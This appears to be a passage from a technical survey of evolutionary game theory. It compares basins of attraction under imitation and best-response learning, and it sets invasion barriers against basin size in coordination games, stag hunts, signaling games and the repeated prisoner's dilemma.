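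### A third action can reverse the outcome

With three strategies, replicator and best-response learners can end up at different conventions from almost every starting state, even if they have full information. Golman and Page show this with the following game, where N is a number greater than 1:

| Own action | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | −N | −1/N |
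| Action 2 | 2 − N³ | 2 | 2 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Actions 1 and 2 are both strict equilibria, so both conventions are locally stable under either rule. Action 3 always earns 0 and is not an equilibrium, because action 2 earns 2 against it. The theorem is that N can be chosen so that the two rules lead to the same outcome from only an arbitrarily small fraction of the starting states.

When N = 5 and a third of the agents use each action, the average payoffs are −1.4 for action 1, −39.7 for action 2 and 0 for action 3, and the population average is −13.7.

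Under the best-response dynamics, every agent who switches at first chooses action 3, so the shares of actions 1 and 2 shrink in proportion. Action 2 earns so little only because it loses heavily to action 1. Once action 1's share falls below 1.6%, action 2 earns more than 0, and agents switch to it until everyone uses it.

Under the replicator dynamics, actions 1 and 3 both grow from the start, action 1 because its payoff of −1.4 is well above the population average. Action 2 quickly disappears. Action 1 lost 5 in every encounter with action 2, and without those losses it earns more than action 3. Eventually the whole population uses action 1.

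Action 3 causes the difference because it is the best reply at first, even though no population stays there. Best-response learners all switch to it, so action 1 disappears before action 2 does. Imitators also adopt any other action that earns more than the average payoff, so action 1 survives long enough to benefit when action 2 collapses. Golman and Page call an action "misleading" if it looks good initially but becomes less attractive as the population changes.

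Their proof also shows how quickly the disagreement grows with N. When N is above 2, the two rules lead to different conventions whenever actions 1 and 2 both start with shares above 1/N. Under a uniform weighting, such states make up (1 − 2/N)² of the total, which is 36% for N = 5 and 96% for N = 100. But when N is 100, one of the payoffs is almost minus a million, and Golman and Page admit that games of this class may be unlikely to arise in the real world. They also examine a three-action game with ordinary payoffs, which Ernan Haruvy and Dale Stahl had used in experiments with people. In that game, the two rules disagree in only a small part of the state space.

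The paper also stated that the overlap vanishes only if the equilibrium strategies are almost never the best reply at the start. In an erratum, Golman and Page corrected this theorem and a similar one about broader classes of learning rules. They had stated both for strict equilibria, but the results hold only for evolutionarily stable strategies whose resistance to mutants does not vanish as the payoffs become more extreme. The erratum leaves the theorem about the three-action game unchanged.

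Castro (2016), in *Learning by replicator and best-response*, found conditions that rule out such extreme disagreement. One sufficient condition is that the game has an unstable equilibrium in which every strategy is in use, and that the replicator dynamics can carry the population away from it toward the convention. The convention's basins under the two rules then overlap in a region of positive size. Golman and Page's game does not meet this condition because it has no equilibrium that uses all three actions. In some games the basins coincide exactly. For example, if agents choose among three conventions and earn 1 for matching and nothing otherwise, both rules lead to whichever convention has the most followers at the start.

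### Stag hunts with more than one way to cooperate

In a second paper, *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt Games With Multiple Actions*, Golman and Page (2009) apply the same comparison to cooperation. They call the replicator dynamics cultural learning, because agents learn from each other's success, and the best-response dynamics individual learning. Each agent chooses either a safe action with a fixed payoff or one of several cooperative actions, each with a payoff that rises as more agents choose it.

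In one worked example, the safe action yields a payoff of 3, and each of two cooperative actions yields 1 plus 5 times the share of agents who use it. A cooperative action therefore yields more than the safe one when its share exceeds 40%. Under individual learning, the population reaches cooperation only if one of the cooperative actions starts above that level. If all starting states are weighted equally, 68% of them lead to cooperation.

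Cultural learning leads to cooperation from more starting states than individual learning does. Suppose that 38% of agents start with the first cooperative action, 30% with the second and 32% with the safe one, and that the actions' payoffs are 2.9, 2.5 and 3, respectively. Individual learners all switch to the safe action, and cooperation dies out. Under cultural learning, the first cooperative action also spreads, at the expense of the second, because its payoff is above the population average of 2.8. Once its share passes 40%, its payoff exceeds that of the safe action, and it takes over. Golman and Page prove that whenever there are at least two cooperative actions, each cooperative convention's basin under cultural learning contains its entire basin under individual learning, plus other states.

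The gap can become very large if some agents exploit others. Golman and Page's first paper includes a stag hunt with four actions:

| Own action | Other is safe | Other cooperates | Other is predatory | Other is naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperate | 1 | N + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Predatory | 0 | 0 | 0 | N² |
| Naive | 0 | 0 | −N² | 0 |

The naive action is a failed attempt at cooperation that predators can exploit. Suppose N is 10 and a quarter of the population uses each action. The average payoff is 25 for predators, 3.5 for cooperators, 2 for safe agents and −25 for naive agents. Individual learners all switch to predation, and the other three groups shrink in proportion. By the time predation has a lower payoff than the safe action, naive agents and cooperators each make up only about 2% of the population. The payoff for cooperators is then just 1.2, so agents switch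 to the safe action rather than cooperation.

Under cultural learning, predators grow in number too. But they gain exactly what the naive agents lose, so predation does not change the population's average payoff of about 1.4. Cooperators earn more than this and keep growing in number until they take over. With N = 100, the two rules lead to different conventions from at least 91% of the starting states.

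The learning rule therefore matters no less when rewards are higher. In the general model with predators, as the benefit of successful cooperation increases, cultural learning leads to cooperation from almost every starting state, however profitable predation is. If the gains from predation increase faster than those from cooperation, individual learning leads to the safe action from almost every starting state.

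Having more ways to cooperate can also make cooperation harder to reach. When the safe payoff is above 3 (on a scale where a lone cooperator earns 1), the basin of the safe action grows towards 100% under both rules as the number of potentially cooperative actions increases. This is partly because all starting states are weighted equally, and when there are many actions, very few starting states have many agents using the same one. Under cultural learning, even turning a naive action into one that works can move some starting states into the safe action's basin, because the new option raises the population's average payoff and the other cooperative actions may then fall below that average and stop growing.

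Imitation is not the better rule in every game. In the three-action game above, best-response learners reach the convention that pays everyone 2, while imitators reach the one that pays 1. It is also hard to tell which rule people use. Golman and Page report that in experiments, the two kinds of rule often fit behaviour about equally well. Outside the laboratory, the number of people who adopt an innovation typically follows an S-shaped curve over time. Imitation produces such a curve and purely individual learning does not, but a mixture of the two would also fit.

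Knowing the basins under each learning rule separately is not enough to predict what a population that mixes the rules will do. In *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up*, Golman (2010) constructs a five-action game in which agents sometimes follow the replicator rule and sometimes copy only the strategy with the highest payoff. When the payoffs are extreme enough, copying only the best leads to action 2 from almost every starting state, the replicator rule leads to action 3, and any fixed mixture of the two rules leads to action 4, even if agents use one of the rules nearly all the time. As in the three-action game, most populations first move towards an action that cannot last, and what happens next depends on how many agents still use each of the other actions.

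### Agents that test each action before choosing

An agent can choose an action by trial even if it has no table of payoffs and can't see other agents' results. Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2021), in *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, analyse agents who test every action k times, each time against a new opponent, and adopt the one with the highest average payoff.

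In the prisoner's dilemma played once with each opponent, defection always earns more. Under the replicator dynamics, defection takes over from every state that contains any defectors. The same happens if agents test each action once (k = 1) and adopt whichever earned more. Let x be the share of cooperators. Cooperation does better in the test only if the agent meets a cooperator when it cooperates and a defector when it defects, which has probability x(1 − x). Since this is less than x, cooperation declines until it is gone. Rajiv Sethi proved in 2000 that defection is globally stable for k = 1, so the population reaches it from every state in which both actions are in use.

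Testing each action twice can change the result completely. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 1 + g and the cooperator gets −l. If g and l are both below 1, cooperation earns more in the trials whenever the agent meets more cooperators in its two trials of cooperation than in its two trials of defection. When the share of cooperators, x, is small, this happens with probability of about 2x, because the agent has two chances to meet a cooperator while cooperating. Cooperation therefore spreads from any small positive share. It stops spreading at about 28%, where the probability of adopting cooperation equals the share of agents who cooperate.

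Arigapudi and colleagues prove that for any k above 1, if g and l are both less than 1/(k − 1), there is a globally stable state with between 28% and 50% cooperation. The percentage rises with k, but the condition on the payoffs becomes stricter. For any given payoffs, defection becomes globally stable again once k is large enough, because agents who test each action many times learn that defection pays more. For k = 2 or 3, whether cooperation survives depends only on l. Defection is globally stable if l is above 1/(k − 1), and between 24% and 33% of agents cooperate if l is below it. With the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments, l is one half, so when agents test each action twice, roughly a quarter of them end up cooperating.

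Under this learning rule, All-Defect remains a strict equilibrium but attracts no population that contains any cooperators, so the rule does more than move the boundary between two basins. The state that attracts these populations instead is not a convention, because every cooperator would earn more by defecting. Cooperation survives because agents keep drawing mistaken conclusions from small samples.

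In coordination games, the same kind of testing can eliminate poor conventions. Suppose agents in pairs earn 5 each if both follow one convention, 2 each if both follow another, and nothing if they differ. When nearly everyone follows the convention that pays 2, an agent who tries the better one twice (k = 2) and meets one other agent using it averages 2.5. The better convention can therefore spread from a small share. If agents test each action three or more times, the convention that pays 2 becomes locally stable, because one such meeting in three trials averages only 1.7. Testing each action fewer times thus helps the better convention here, whereas in a stag hunt where agents choose the best reply to a sample of other agents' actions, a small sample destroys the better convention.

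Arigapudi and colleagues cite Friederike Mengel's review of 29 laboratory sessions of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma as evidence that people may learn by testing. On average, 37% of choices were cooperative. Cooperation fell as l increased but did not depend on g, which broadly agrees with the model. The model matches the overall level of cooperation less well. The median l was 1, so for agents who test each action three times, the model predicts no cooperation in at least half of the sessions. Random errors or a concern for fairness could also produce an average of 37%.

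## When do resistance to invasion and basin size disagree?

In a game with two strategies that are both strict equilibria, a convention's invasion barrier and its basin size are equal. With three or more strategies, they can differ widely because mutants also meet other kinds of mutant, and their payoffs in those encounters can decide the outcome.

### A convention that beats each rival but not both

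Suppose agents choose among three strategies with these payoffs:

| Own strategy | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 9 | 100 | 0 |

A is a strict equilibrium, since it earns 10 against itself and the others earn only 9 against it. If B is the only rival, A earns 1 more than B whether the opponent plays A (10 against 9) or B (1 against 0). Under the replicator dynamics, A therefore drives out B however small A's starting share is. The same is true of C, so against either rival alone, A's barrier and basin are both as large as possible.

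Now suppose both rivals are present, with shares b and c. A's average payoff exceeds B's by 1 − 100c and C's by 1 − 100b. So A earns more than B only while C's share is below 1%, and more than C only while B's share is below 1%. If 96% of the population play A and 2% play each rival, A averages 9.64 while B and C average 10.64. Both rivals grow, and each one's growth raises the other's payoff. The population ends up half B and half C, with an average payoff of 50.

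In every state with more than 1% of each rival, A's share falls and neither rival's share can fall back below 1%, so all of these states lead away from A. If B's share dropped to exactly 1%, for example, A and C would earn the same and B would earn more than either, so B would grow again. Under the uniform weighting, these states make up 0.98², or 96%, of the total. Most of the other 4% also lead away from A. With 50% A, 49.5% B and 0.5% C, for instance, C earns an average of 54 and A earns 5.5, so C soon passes 1%. A's basin covers less than 0.1% of the states.

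The barriers of 100% are misleading only because each was computed against a single rival. A mutant that plays B half the time and C half the time earns 9 against A and an average of 50 against its own kind, while A earns 1 against it. A lone mutant among A players earns 1 less than they do, and a lone A player among these mutants earns 49 less than they do, so the barrier is 1/(1 + 49), or 2%. No other mixture of B and C has a lower barrier, and A can repel any invasion in which the two rivals together make up less than 2% of the population.

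Even the right barrier differs from basin size, because a barrier is a distance from the convention and basin size is a volume. Suppose a convention can repel every mixture of rivals that makes up less than half the population. This guarantees a basin covering 50% of the states with one rival, 25% with two, and about 0.1% with ten. The actual basin may be much larger, but adding strategies can shrink it without changing the barrier.

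### Why comparing strategies in pairs is not enough

Dal Bó and Pujals (2018) proved in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* that this kind of failure can be arbitrarily severe. For any small number λ, there is a three-strategy game in which the established strategy drives out either rival alone, yet a mixture of the two rivals attracts every state outside two narrow strips. The strips, where one of the rivals is almost absent, get thinner as λ gets smaller.

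Their construction has the same structure as the example above. The two rivals lose equally against the established strategy, and each does poorly against its own kind. But each earns a bonus from meeting the other, roughly 1/λ times a lone mutant's loss. In the example the loss is 1 and the bonus is 100, so λ is about 1%. If B and C earned 1,000 from each other, the two thresholds would fall to 0.1%, and more than 99% of states would lead away from A.

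The theorem holds however low the cap on payoffs, since dividing every payoff by a million slows the dynamics without moving any boundary. A's barrier depends on the size of the bonus relative to the loss. If B and C earned 9.99 against A instead of 9, they would need to earn only 3 from each other, not 100, for the barrier to be about 2%. A convention is therefore most exposed to this problem when its mutants lose very little.

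Comparing strategies three at a time is enough to guarantee some resistance. Dal Bó and Pujals give a sufficient condition, which for a strict equilibrium works as follows:

1. Take two rivals, and add up how much more each earns against the other than the established strategy would earn there.
2. Add what each of them loses as a lone mutant.
3. Divide the total by the larger of those two losses.
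4. Repeat for every pair of rivals, including each rival paired with itself, and call the largest result M₀.

If M₀ is positive, the established strategy recovers from any invasion whose total share is below 1/M₀, however many rivals take part. In the example, M₀ is (99 + 99 + 1 + 1)/1 = 200, which guarantees recovery from invasions below 0.5%. This guarantee is cautious, since the true limit is 2%. Checking triples is enough because every encounter is between two agents, so a rival can benefit from other rivals only by meeting them one at a time. Dal Bó and Pujals apply the condition to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where win-stay lose-shift is one of the strategies that satisfy it.

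### When populations settle on something that is not an ESS

In the example, A is an ESS but attracts almost no populations. Populations can also settle on a convention that is not an ESS, as in the signaling game described earlier. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games*, simulated a version with three equally likely states, three signals and three acts, in which both players earn 1 if the act suits the state and nothing otherwise. About 4.7% of the starting points led to partial pooling, where senders use the same signal for two of the states. Partial pooling is not an ESS, because every ESS in this game involves perfect communication.

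Suppose senders use signal 1 for both state 1 and state 2. In state 3, some send signal 2 and others send signal 3. Receivers take act 3 after signal 2 or 3, but after signal 1 half of them take act 1 and half take act 2. Communication then always succeeds in state 3 and succeeds half the time in states 1 and 2, which makes two thirds of the time overall.

A spare signal could tell states 1 and 2 apart, but a sender who starts using it does worse. If the sender uses signal 2 for state 2, receivers take it to mean state 3, so the sender always fails in state 2. It still succeeds half the time in state 1, and always in state 3 if it uses signal 3 there, for an average success rate of one half. Receivers could learn the new meaning, but they gain nothing until enough senders use it. This partial pooling state is still not an ESS, because a sender who changes how often it uses signals 2 and 3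 in state 3 earns the same. Selection keeps the population among the partial pooling states but does not return it to the precise mix it started from.

With only two equally likely states, almost every population learns to communicate perfectly. If one state is nine times as likely as the other, perfect communication is no longer assured, because a receiver who ignores the signals and always takes the action that suits the common state is right 90% of the time. *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* also finds pooling among agents that learn by reinforcement when there are more than two states.

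The 4.7% figure applies to a population in which no new behaviour appears after the start. When Huttegger and colleagues added mutation at a rate of 0.1% or 1%, every simulation of the large-population model ended close to perfect communication. They also simulated finite populations of senders and receivers, in which chance plays a part. This table gives the percentage of runs that ended at or near perfect communication:

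| Senders (and as many receivers) | No mutation | 1% mutation | 5% mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93% | 94% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 41% | 63% | 80% |

Mutation helped at every size, although it also caused occasional misunderstandings that lowered the average payoff. The figures for 1% mutation might well have been higher with longer runs. Each agent had only about a hundred chances to change its strategy, and by the paper's calculations for a simplified version of the game, a population leaves partial pooling very slowly at that mutation rate. So in this game, the ESS test is a better guide to populations with steady mutation than to populations without it.

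### A convention that is stable but hard to reach

Maynard Smith devised the Sir Philip Sidney game in 1991 to show how a signal can stay honest because sending it reduces the sender's payoff. A child is either needy or healthy, and only the child knows which. It can send such a signal or stay silent, and its parent then decides whether to give it a resource. Because parent and child are related, each also values the other's payoff to some degree.

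Suppose a child that gets the resource has a payoff of 1. Without it, a needy child gets 0.1 and a healthy child 0.6. Signaling costs the child 0.3. The parent gets 1 if it keeps the resource and 0.7 if it gives it away, and parent and child each add half of the other's payoff to their own. If parents give only to children who signal, the child's totals are:

| Child | Signals and receives | Stays silent and goes without |
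|---|---|---|
| Needy | 1.05 | 0.6 |
| Healthy | 1.05 | 1.1 |

A needy child does better by signaling and a healthy one by staying silent. The parent does better by giving only when it sees the signal. Honest signaling is therefore a strict equilibrium, and it is the only ESS.

But in another equilibrium, children never signal and parents always give. If half of the children are needy, both sides do better in this one. Children average 1.35 instead of 1.075, and parents average 1.2 instead of 1.175. Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann pointed out in 1997 that no communication can be better for both parties in this game. The equilibrium is not an ESS because, when nobody signals, parents who always give do exactly as well as parents who give only to silent children. With other payoffs or fewer needy children, the equilibrium without signals may be one in which parents never give.

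Huttegger and Zollman found versions of the game in which honest signaling was the only ESS but fewer than 20% of random starting populations reached it. In *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, Kane and Zollman (2015) checked whether these versions were unusual. They randomly drew 1,000 sets of payoffs that make honest signaling an equilibrium despite a conflict of interest, and ran each game from 1,000 starting points. Honest signaling had an extremely small basin in almost half of the games.

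Honest signaling tended to have a larger basin when signals cost less, which is a problem for the theory that cost makes signals honest. In the example above, a healthy child that signals loses 0.05. If the signal cost 0.5 instead of 0.3, the child would lose 0.25, so parents would be better protected against lying. But given Kane and Zollman's results, fewer populations would be likely to reach honest signaling.

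Some communication can survive even when the penalty for signaling is too small to stop healthy children from lying. Suppose the penalty is only 0.1 and a quarter of the children are needy. In one equilibrium, all needy children and half of the healthy ones signal, and parents give to 40% of those who signal. Populations near this equilibrium can cycle around it, because more lying makes parents less generous, which makes lying less rewarding, and so on. The equilibrium is not an ESS, but Kane and Zollman found that hybrid equilibria like this one evolved far more often than honest signaling, even in a game that offered both a low-penalty and a high-penalty signal.

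In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) had pairs of reinforcement learners play the game. Most did not learn honest signaling. They usually settled on no signal, with or without a gift depending on the payoffs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the paper reports cases in which the recipient was always needy or never needy. In either case a signal conveys no information, so it is unsurprising that the agents did not learn to give up payoff to send one.

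### Cooperation after a period of defection

In the prisoner's dilemma with restarts, the cooperative convention with the highest payoff can be strict and yet have a smaller basin than conventions with lower payoffs. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies agents that each follow a fixed sequence of moves and repeat the last one indefinitely. Two agents continue as long as their moves match, and both return to the start of their sequences as soon as the moves differ. Restarting represents a common problem in large populations, where a defector can escape punishment by finding a new partner.

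A cooperative sequence has to begin with some mutual defection, which the literature calls a hazing period. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, an agent that defects when its partner cooperates gains 2 in that round. It must then repeat the hazing period, losing 2 for every round of mutual defection. For a patient agent, a one-round hazing period cancels the gain, and a longer one makes defecting a net loss. Stable cooperative sequences therefore start with at least two defections and end with cooperation, with any moves in between. With seven moves, that gives sixteen stable cooperative sequences, as well as the sequence that always defects.

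The closest of these to always defect is last-step cooperation, which defects until the final move and cooperates from then on. Every other sequence cooperates at some earlier point. Until then, always defect and last-step cooperation make the same moves, so they earn the same against it. Which of the two earns more overall depends only on how common they are relative to each other. If m is the number of moves and future payoffs count for γ times as much with each round of delay, always defect earns more when the number of defectors per last-step cooperator is above

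φ = [(R − P)(γ + γ² + … + γᵐ⁻¹) − (T − R)]/P

The sum is what a last-step cooperator gains from continued cooperation over the next m − 1 rounds, and T − R is the immediate gain from defecting. Under the replicator dynamics, a population that starts below this boundary can never end up at always defect. With all states weighted equally, the basin of always defect is therefore at most 1/(1 + φ). For γ = 0.99, this gives:

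| Number of moves | φ | Largest possible basin of always defect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 | 34% |
| 5 | 5.8 | 15% |
| 7 | 9.6 | 9% |
| 20 | 32.4 | 3% |

With three moves the boundary is exact, so last-step cooperation attracts the other 66%. As sequences get longer and agents more patient, the basin of always defect shrinks towards zero, although always defect remains a strict equilibrium. An invasion test with last-step cooperation as the mutant would show this decline, because the barrier of always defect against it is also 1/(1 + φ).

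Invasion resistance and basin size disagree for the cooperative sequence with the highest payoff, which defects twice and then always cooperates. Suppose an agent playing this sequence meets one that defects three times before cooperating. Both defect twice, then the first cooperates while the second defects, and they start again. Over each three-round cycle, the more cooperative agent earns 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 and the other earns 1 + 1 + 5 = 7, or 0.67 and 2.33 a round. If agents are very patient, each sequence averages 3 a round against itself, because the opening rounds hardly count.

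A lone user of the longer hazing period therefore loses 0.67 a round, and a lone user of the shorter one loses 2.33. The barriers are 22% for the best-paying sequence and 78% for its rival. The longer hazing period has the advantage because, where two sequences first differ, the one that cooperates gets nothing and the one that defects gets 5. The same calculation gives 22% for the best-paying sequence against any other stable cooperative sequence, regardless of their length.

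The basin of the best-paying sequence, however, shrinks as sequences get longer and the number of rivals grows. Russell and colleagues estimated basin sizes from 100,000 starting points and found that, with seven moves, the largest basins belonged to sequences with longer hazing periods. There are 128 possible sequences of seven moves, so the best-paying one starts with less than 1% of the population on average. Most of the other stable sequences can exploit it before it becomes common.

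These results depend on reliable restarts and a large, well-mixed population. If partners sometimes have to start again even though their moves matched, they go through the hazing period more often and gain less from cooperating. The bound on the basin of always defect then no longer falls to zero. With the payoffs above, no cooperative sequence is stable if these unwarranted restarts happen in half or more of the rounds.

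### Is a test that ignores the dynamics more general?

Testing for an ESS requires only the payoffs. Researchers do not need to know how often mutations occur, how large the population is or exactly how its members learn, all of which may be uncertain. Huttegger and Zollman call this "dynamics agnosticism" and think it explains why so many biologists rely on the test. A basin size, by contrast, holds only for a particular learning rule and weighting of the starting points, and a more detailed model is more likely to get some of its details wrong.

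Huttegger and Zollman accept that an ESS is stable under a wide range of dynamics, but they object to treating a game's ESSs as a list of its likely outcomes. Maynard Smith's warning about games with more than one ESS would not have helped here, since relying on ESSs can be misleading even when the Sir Philip Sidney game has exactly one. They expect similar problems in many games where one player moves after seeing another's move. Strategies in such games often include responses to moves that nobody makes, and these lead to payoff ties that rule out an ESS.

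Counting neutrally stable strategies as well would not be enough either. This would include the equilibria without communication, but also unimportant states. For example, if every strategy in a game always earned the same payoff, all of them would be neutrally stable and none would be a useful prediction.

They also argue that a high signal cost may explain why honest signaling persists once it is established. But if the same cost means that hardly any population would ever reach honest signaling, it is doubtful that cost explains why we see it in nature. A researcher who tested only for stability would miss this problem.

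Huttegger and Zollman therefore recommend using both methods, first finding the equilibria and then studying the dynamics. They acknowledge that their results rest largely on the replicator dynamics and may not carry over to small populations or to agents who meet only their neighbours. When Zollman simulated agents on a grid who signaled only to their neighbours, every run ended with two signaling systems side by side, an outcome that neither the ESS test nor the replicator dynamics would suggest.

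The case for not assuming particular learning or evolutionary dynamics is also weaker for learning agents than it may be for animals, because even the local stability of an ESS depends on how agents learn, as the stag hunt with samples of three showed.

Measuring the invasion barrier against the worst mixture of rivals is a partial compromise. This requires only the payoffs, not a simulation, and it reveals A's weakness in the three-strategy example. But it would not have revealed the problem with honest signaling, because a convention can resist invasion well even if few populations reach it.

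## Which strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma keep a large basin against every mix of rivals?

How well a strategy resists the worst mixture of rivals depends on which rivals are available, and the repeated prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many possible strategies. A strategy that resists every mixture drawn from one list of rivals may fail once the list includes another. Dal Bó and Pujals therefore looked for strategies whose resistance does not depend on the list.

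### One guarantee for every set of rivals

A strategy has a uniformly large basin of attraction if, for some fixed K above zero, it drives out any group of invaders that makes up at most a share K of the population. The same K must work for every finite set of rival strategies, in any proportions, whenever players are patient enough (the continuation probability δ is close to 1) and mistakes are rare enough. A mistake is a move that comes out as the opposite of the one the player intended, and both players see only the moves actually made.

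This definition connects the two measures of stability. K is a lower limit on the invasion barrier, and because the invaders can be any mixture, every state with a total invader share of up to K lies in the basin. But "large" means only that changing the rivals or the players' patience cannot make the barrier arbitrarily small. A fixed barrier guarantees a smaller share of all states as rivals are added, so a strategy with a uniformly large basin may still attract few randomly chosen starting populations.

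The requirement is still much stronger than being an ESS. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* showed that always defect is an ESS once players make mistakes. However, an ESS can have an invasion barrier that shrinks to zero as matches get longer.

### Fudenberg and Maskin's earlier result

The idea that mistakes favour cooperation goes back to Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin's *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games* (1990). Maskin's *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games* (2009) illustrates it with a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 0 each, and a defector facing a cooperator earns 3 while the cooperator loses 1. The examples below use these payoffs unless otherwise stated.

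Suppose everyone alternates between cooperating and defecting, in step with their partner, and defects forever once anyone breaks the pattern. Each player averages 1 a round. If nobody makes mistakes, no single mutant can do better, because one that breaks the pattern averages at most 0 from then on, and one that keeps to it earns the same as everyone else. Cooperating only in every third round resists single mutants just as well and averages two thirds, and adding more defections can bring the average arbitrarily close to 0.

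If players occasionally make mistakes, a mutant can invade by behaving differently only after a mistake has broken the pattern. It cooperates once as a signal. If its partner cooperates in the same round, it cooperates from then on, and otherwise it defects forever. Against the established strategy, the mutant loses payoff only in the signalling round, which doesn't change its long-run average. When two mutants meet, they earn almost 2 a round after the mistake, while an alternating player in the same position earns 0.

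Fudenberg and Maskin's 1990 theorem generalises this argument. Bernergård (2010), in a summary with the same title, sets out the assumptions:

- Strategies have finite complexity, which Bernergård takes to mean that a machine with finitely many internal states could carry them out.
- Players care only about their long-run average payoff.
- Mistakes are so rare that they only break ties. Players compare two strategies by what they earn without mistakes, then, if those payoffs are equal, by what they earn after one mistake, and so on.

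Under these assumptions, and with a stability test that allows ties, evolutionarily stable strategies exist in the prisoner's dilemma, and every one earns the full cooperative payoff against itself. To prove this, Fudenberg and Maskin look at the history after which the established strategy does worst against itself. Such a history exists because the strategy has finite complexity. If play after that history is inefficient, a mutant can signal there and return to the established strategy if it gets no answer. The established strategy does no worse after any other history, so a mutant whose signal goes unanswered loses nothing on average, while two mutants that recognise each other earn more.

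The prisoner's dilemma suits this argument because only mutual cooperation gives the two players the highest total payoff. Maskin describes a different game in which the players settle on a payoff of 2 each, although other outcomes total 5. If one player deviates, the pair moves permanently to an outcome that gives the deviator 1 and the other player 4. This punishment yields the maximum total, so mutants have no inefficiency to exploit.

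In later work, Fudenberg and Maskin allowed for impatience and a small positive probability of mistakes. Dal Bó and Pujals describe that version as requiring one barrier that holds against any single rival, for all sufficiently patient and accurate players. Dal Bó and Pujals drop the limit on complexity and allow any finite combination of rivals to invade together, but they prove full efficiency only for some strategies.

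### Why always defect and grim fail

Comparing always defect with grim is enough to show that always defect does not have a uniformly large basin. A lone grim player among defectors loses 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards, however long the match. A lone defector among grim players earns 3 in total, while two grim players earn 2/(1 − δ) each. In matches of ten rounds on average, the defector earns 20 − 3 = 17 less than a grim player would, so the barrier of always defect against grim is 1/(1 + 17), or 5.6%. For a hundred rounds it is 0.5%, and it goes to zero as matches get longer. Roger Myerson proved this in 1991 for players who make no mistakes, and Dal Bó and Pujals show that rare mistakes do not change it.

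Grim has the same weakness, but it appears only after a mistake. A forgiving rival could play exactly like grim unless exactly one player defects in round 1. In that case, it cooperates in round 2 and plays grim from there, ignoring what happened in round 1. The next table shows the payoffs when one player defects by mistake in round 1. That player's payoff is listed first in each pair, and in the mixed match that player uses grim.

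| Match | Round 1 | Round 2 | Each later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim and grim | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Grim and forgiving rival | 3, −1 | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Two forgiving rivals | 3, −1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

From round 2 on, grim earns the same as always defect, and the forgiving rival earns the same as grim does in a fresh match. Grim's barrier against this rival is therefore the same 5.6% for ten rounds and 0.5% for a hundred rounds.

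Making mistakes rarer does not enlarge grim's basin against the forgiving strategy. The two strategies earn different payoffs only in matches that open with a mistake, so a lone forgiving player's loss among grim players and a lone grim player's loss among forgiving ones are both proportional to the chance of a mistake. That chance cancels in the ratio of the two losses, which determines the share of forgiving players needed to invade. Rarer mistakes slow the invasion but do not change the share it needs.

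Dal Bó and Pujals extend the argument to every unforgiving strategy, meaning one that defects forever after some finite sequence of moves, whatever happens next. For example, a strategy that overlooks ninety-nine defections but never forgives the hundredth is unforgiving. A rival can copy it until the hundredth defection and then try to restart cooperation, which creates the same barrier. Such an invasion would be extremely slow, since almost no match reaches a hundredth defection.

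### Why a symmetric strategy has to cooperate

A strategy can forgive and still waste payoff, for example by cooperating only every second round. Dal Bó and Pujals prove that no such strategy has a uniformly large basin if it is symmetric, meaning that it responds to what happened regardless of who did it. Two players who both use a symmetric strategy therefore always intend the same move. Of the five rules introduced at the start, only tit for tat is not symmetric, because after a one-sided defection one player retaliates while the other cooperates.

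The proof again uses a rival that cooperates where the established strategy would defect, and keeps cooperating if its partner does the same. Dal Bó and Pujals call this a "secret handshake", a term from a 1990 paper by Robson. The established strategy can protect itself by punishing failed handshakes, but both players return to the same symmetric rule after a failed handshake, so the punishment lowers the punisher's payoff as much as the other player's. Play during the punishment is also inefficient, which gives another rival an opportunity to offer a handshake.

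The alternating strategy in Maskin's example has a substantial barrier against some rivals, but the barrier vanishes against others. Players average 1 a round during the alternation and 0 after a failed handshake. If they are very patient, a lone rival that tries a handshake during the alternation loses 1 a round. A lone alternating player among such rivals loses 2 a round, because it earns 0 while they earn 2. The barrier against this rival is therefore 1/(1 + 2), or one third. But once both players are defecting forever, no harsher punishment is left. A rival that waits until then to offer its handshake loses only one round's payoff, so the barrier against it disappears.

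A more elaborate system of punishments only postpones the problem. Let v be the average payoff where the rival offers its handshake, and w the average after the handshake fails. The barrier is then

(v − w)/[(v − w) + (2 − w)]

To keep this at 10% or more, 2 − w must be at least 9/8 of 2 − v, so each punishment must fall short of full cooperation by at least an eighth more than the play it protects. If play starts out averaging 1, the sixth punishment in the chain would have to average less than 0. That is impossible, because two players who always make the same intended move earn either 2 or 0 in each round. A smaller barrier allows a longer chain, but the shortfall still grows at every step until it exceeds 2, the largest possible.

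A symmetric strategy can keep a large basin against every mix of rivals only if it earns the full cooperative payoff against itself after every possible sequence of moves, in the limit of great patience and rare mistakes. This rules out Grudge, which rarely returns to cooperation after a mistake. Of the three ESSs with a one-round memory described earlier, only win-stay lose-shift remains.

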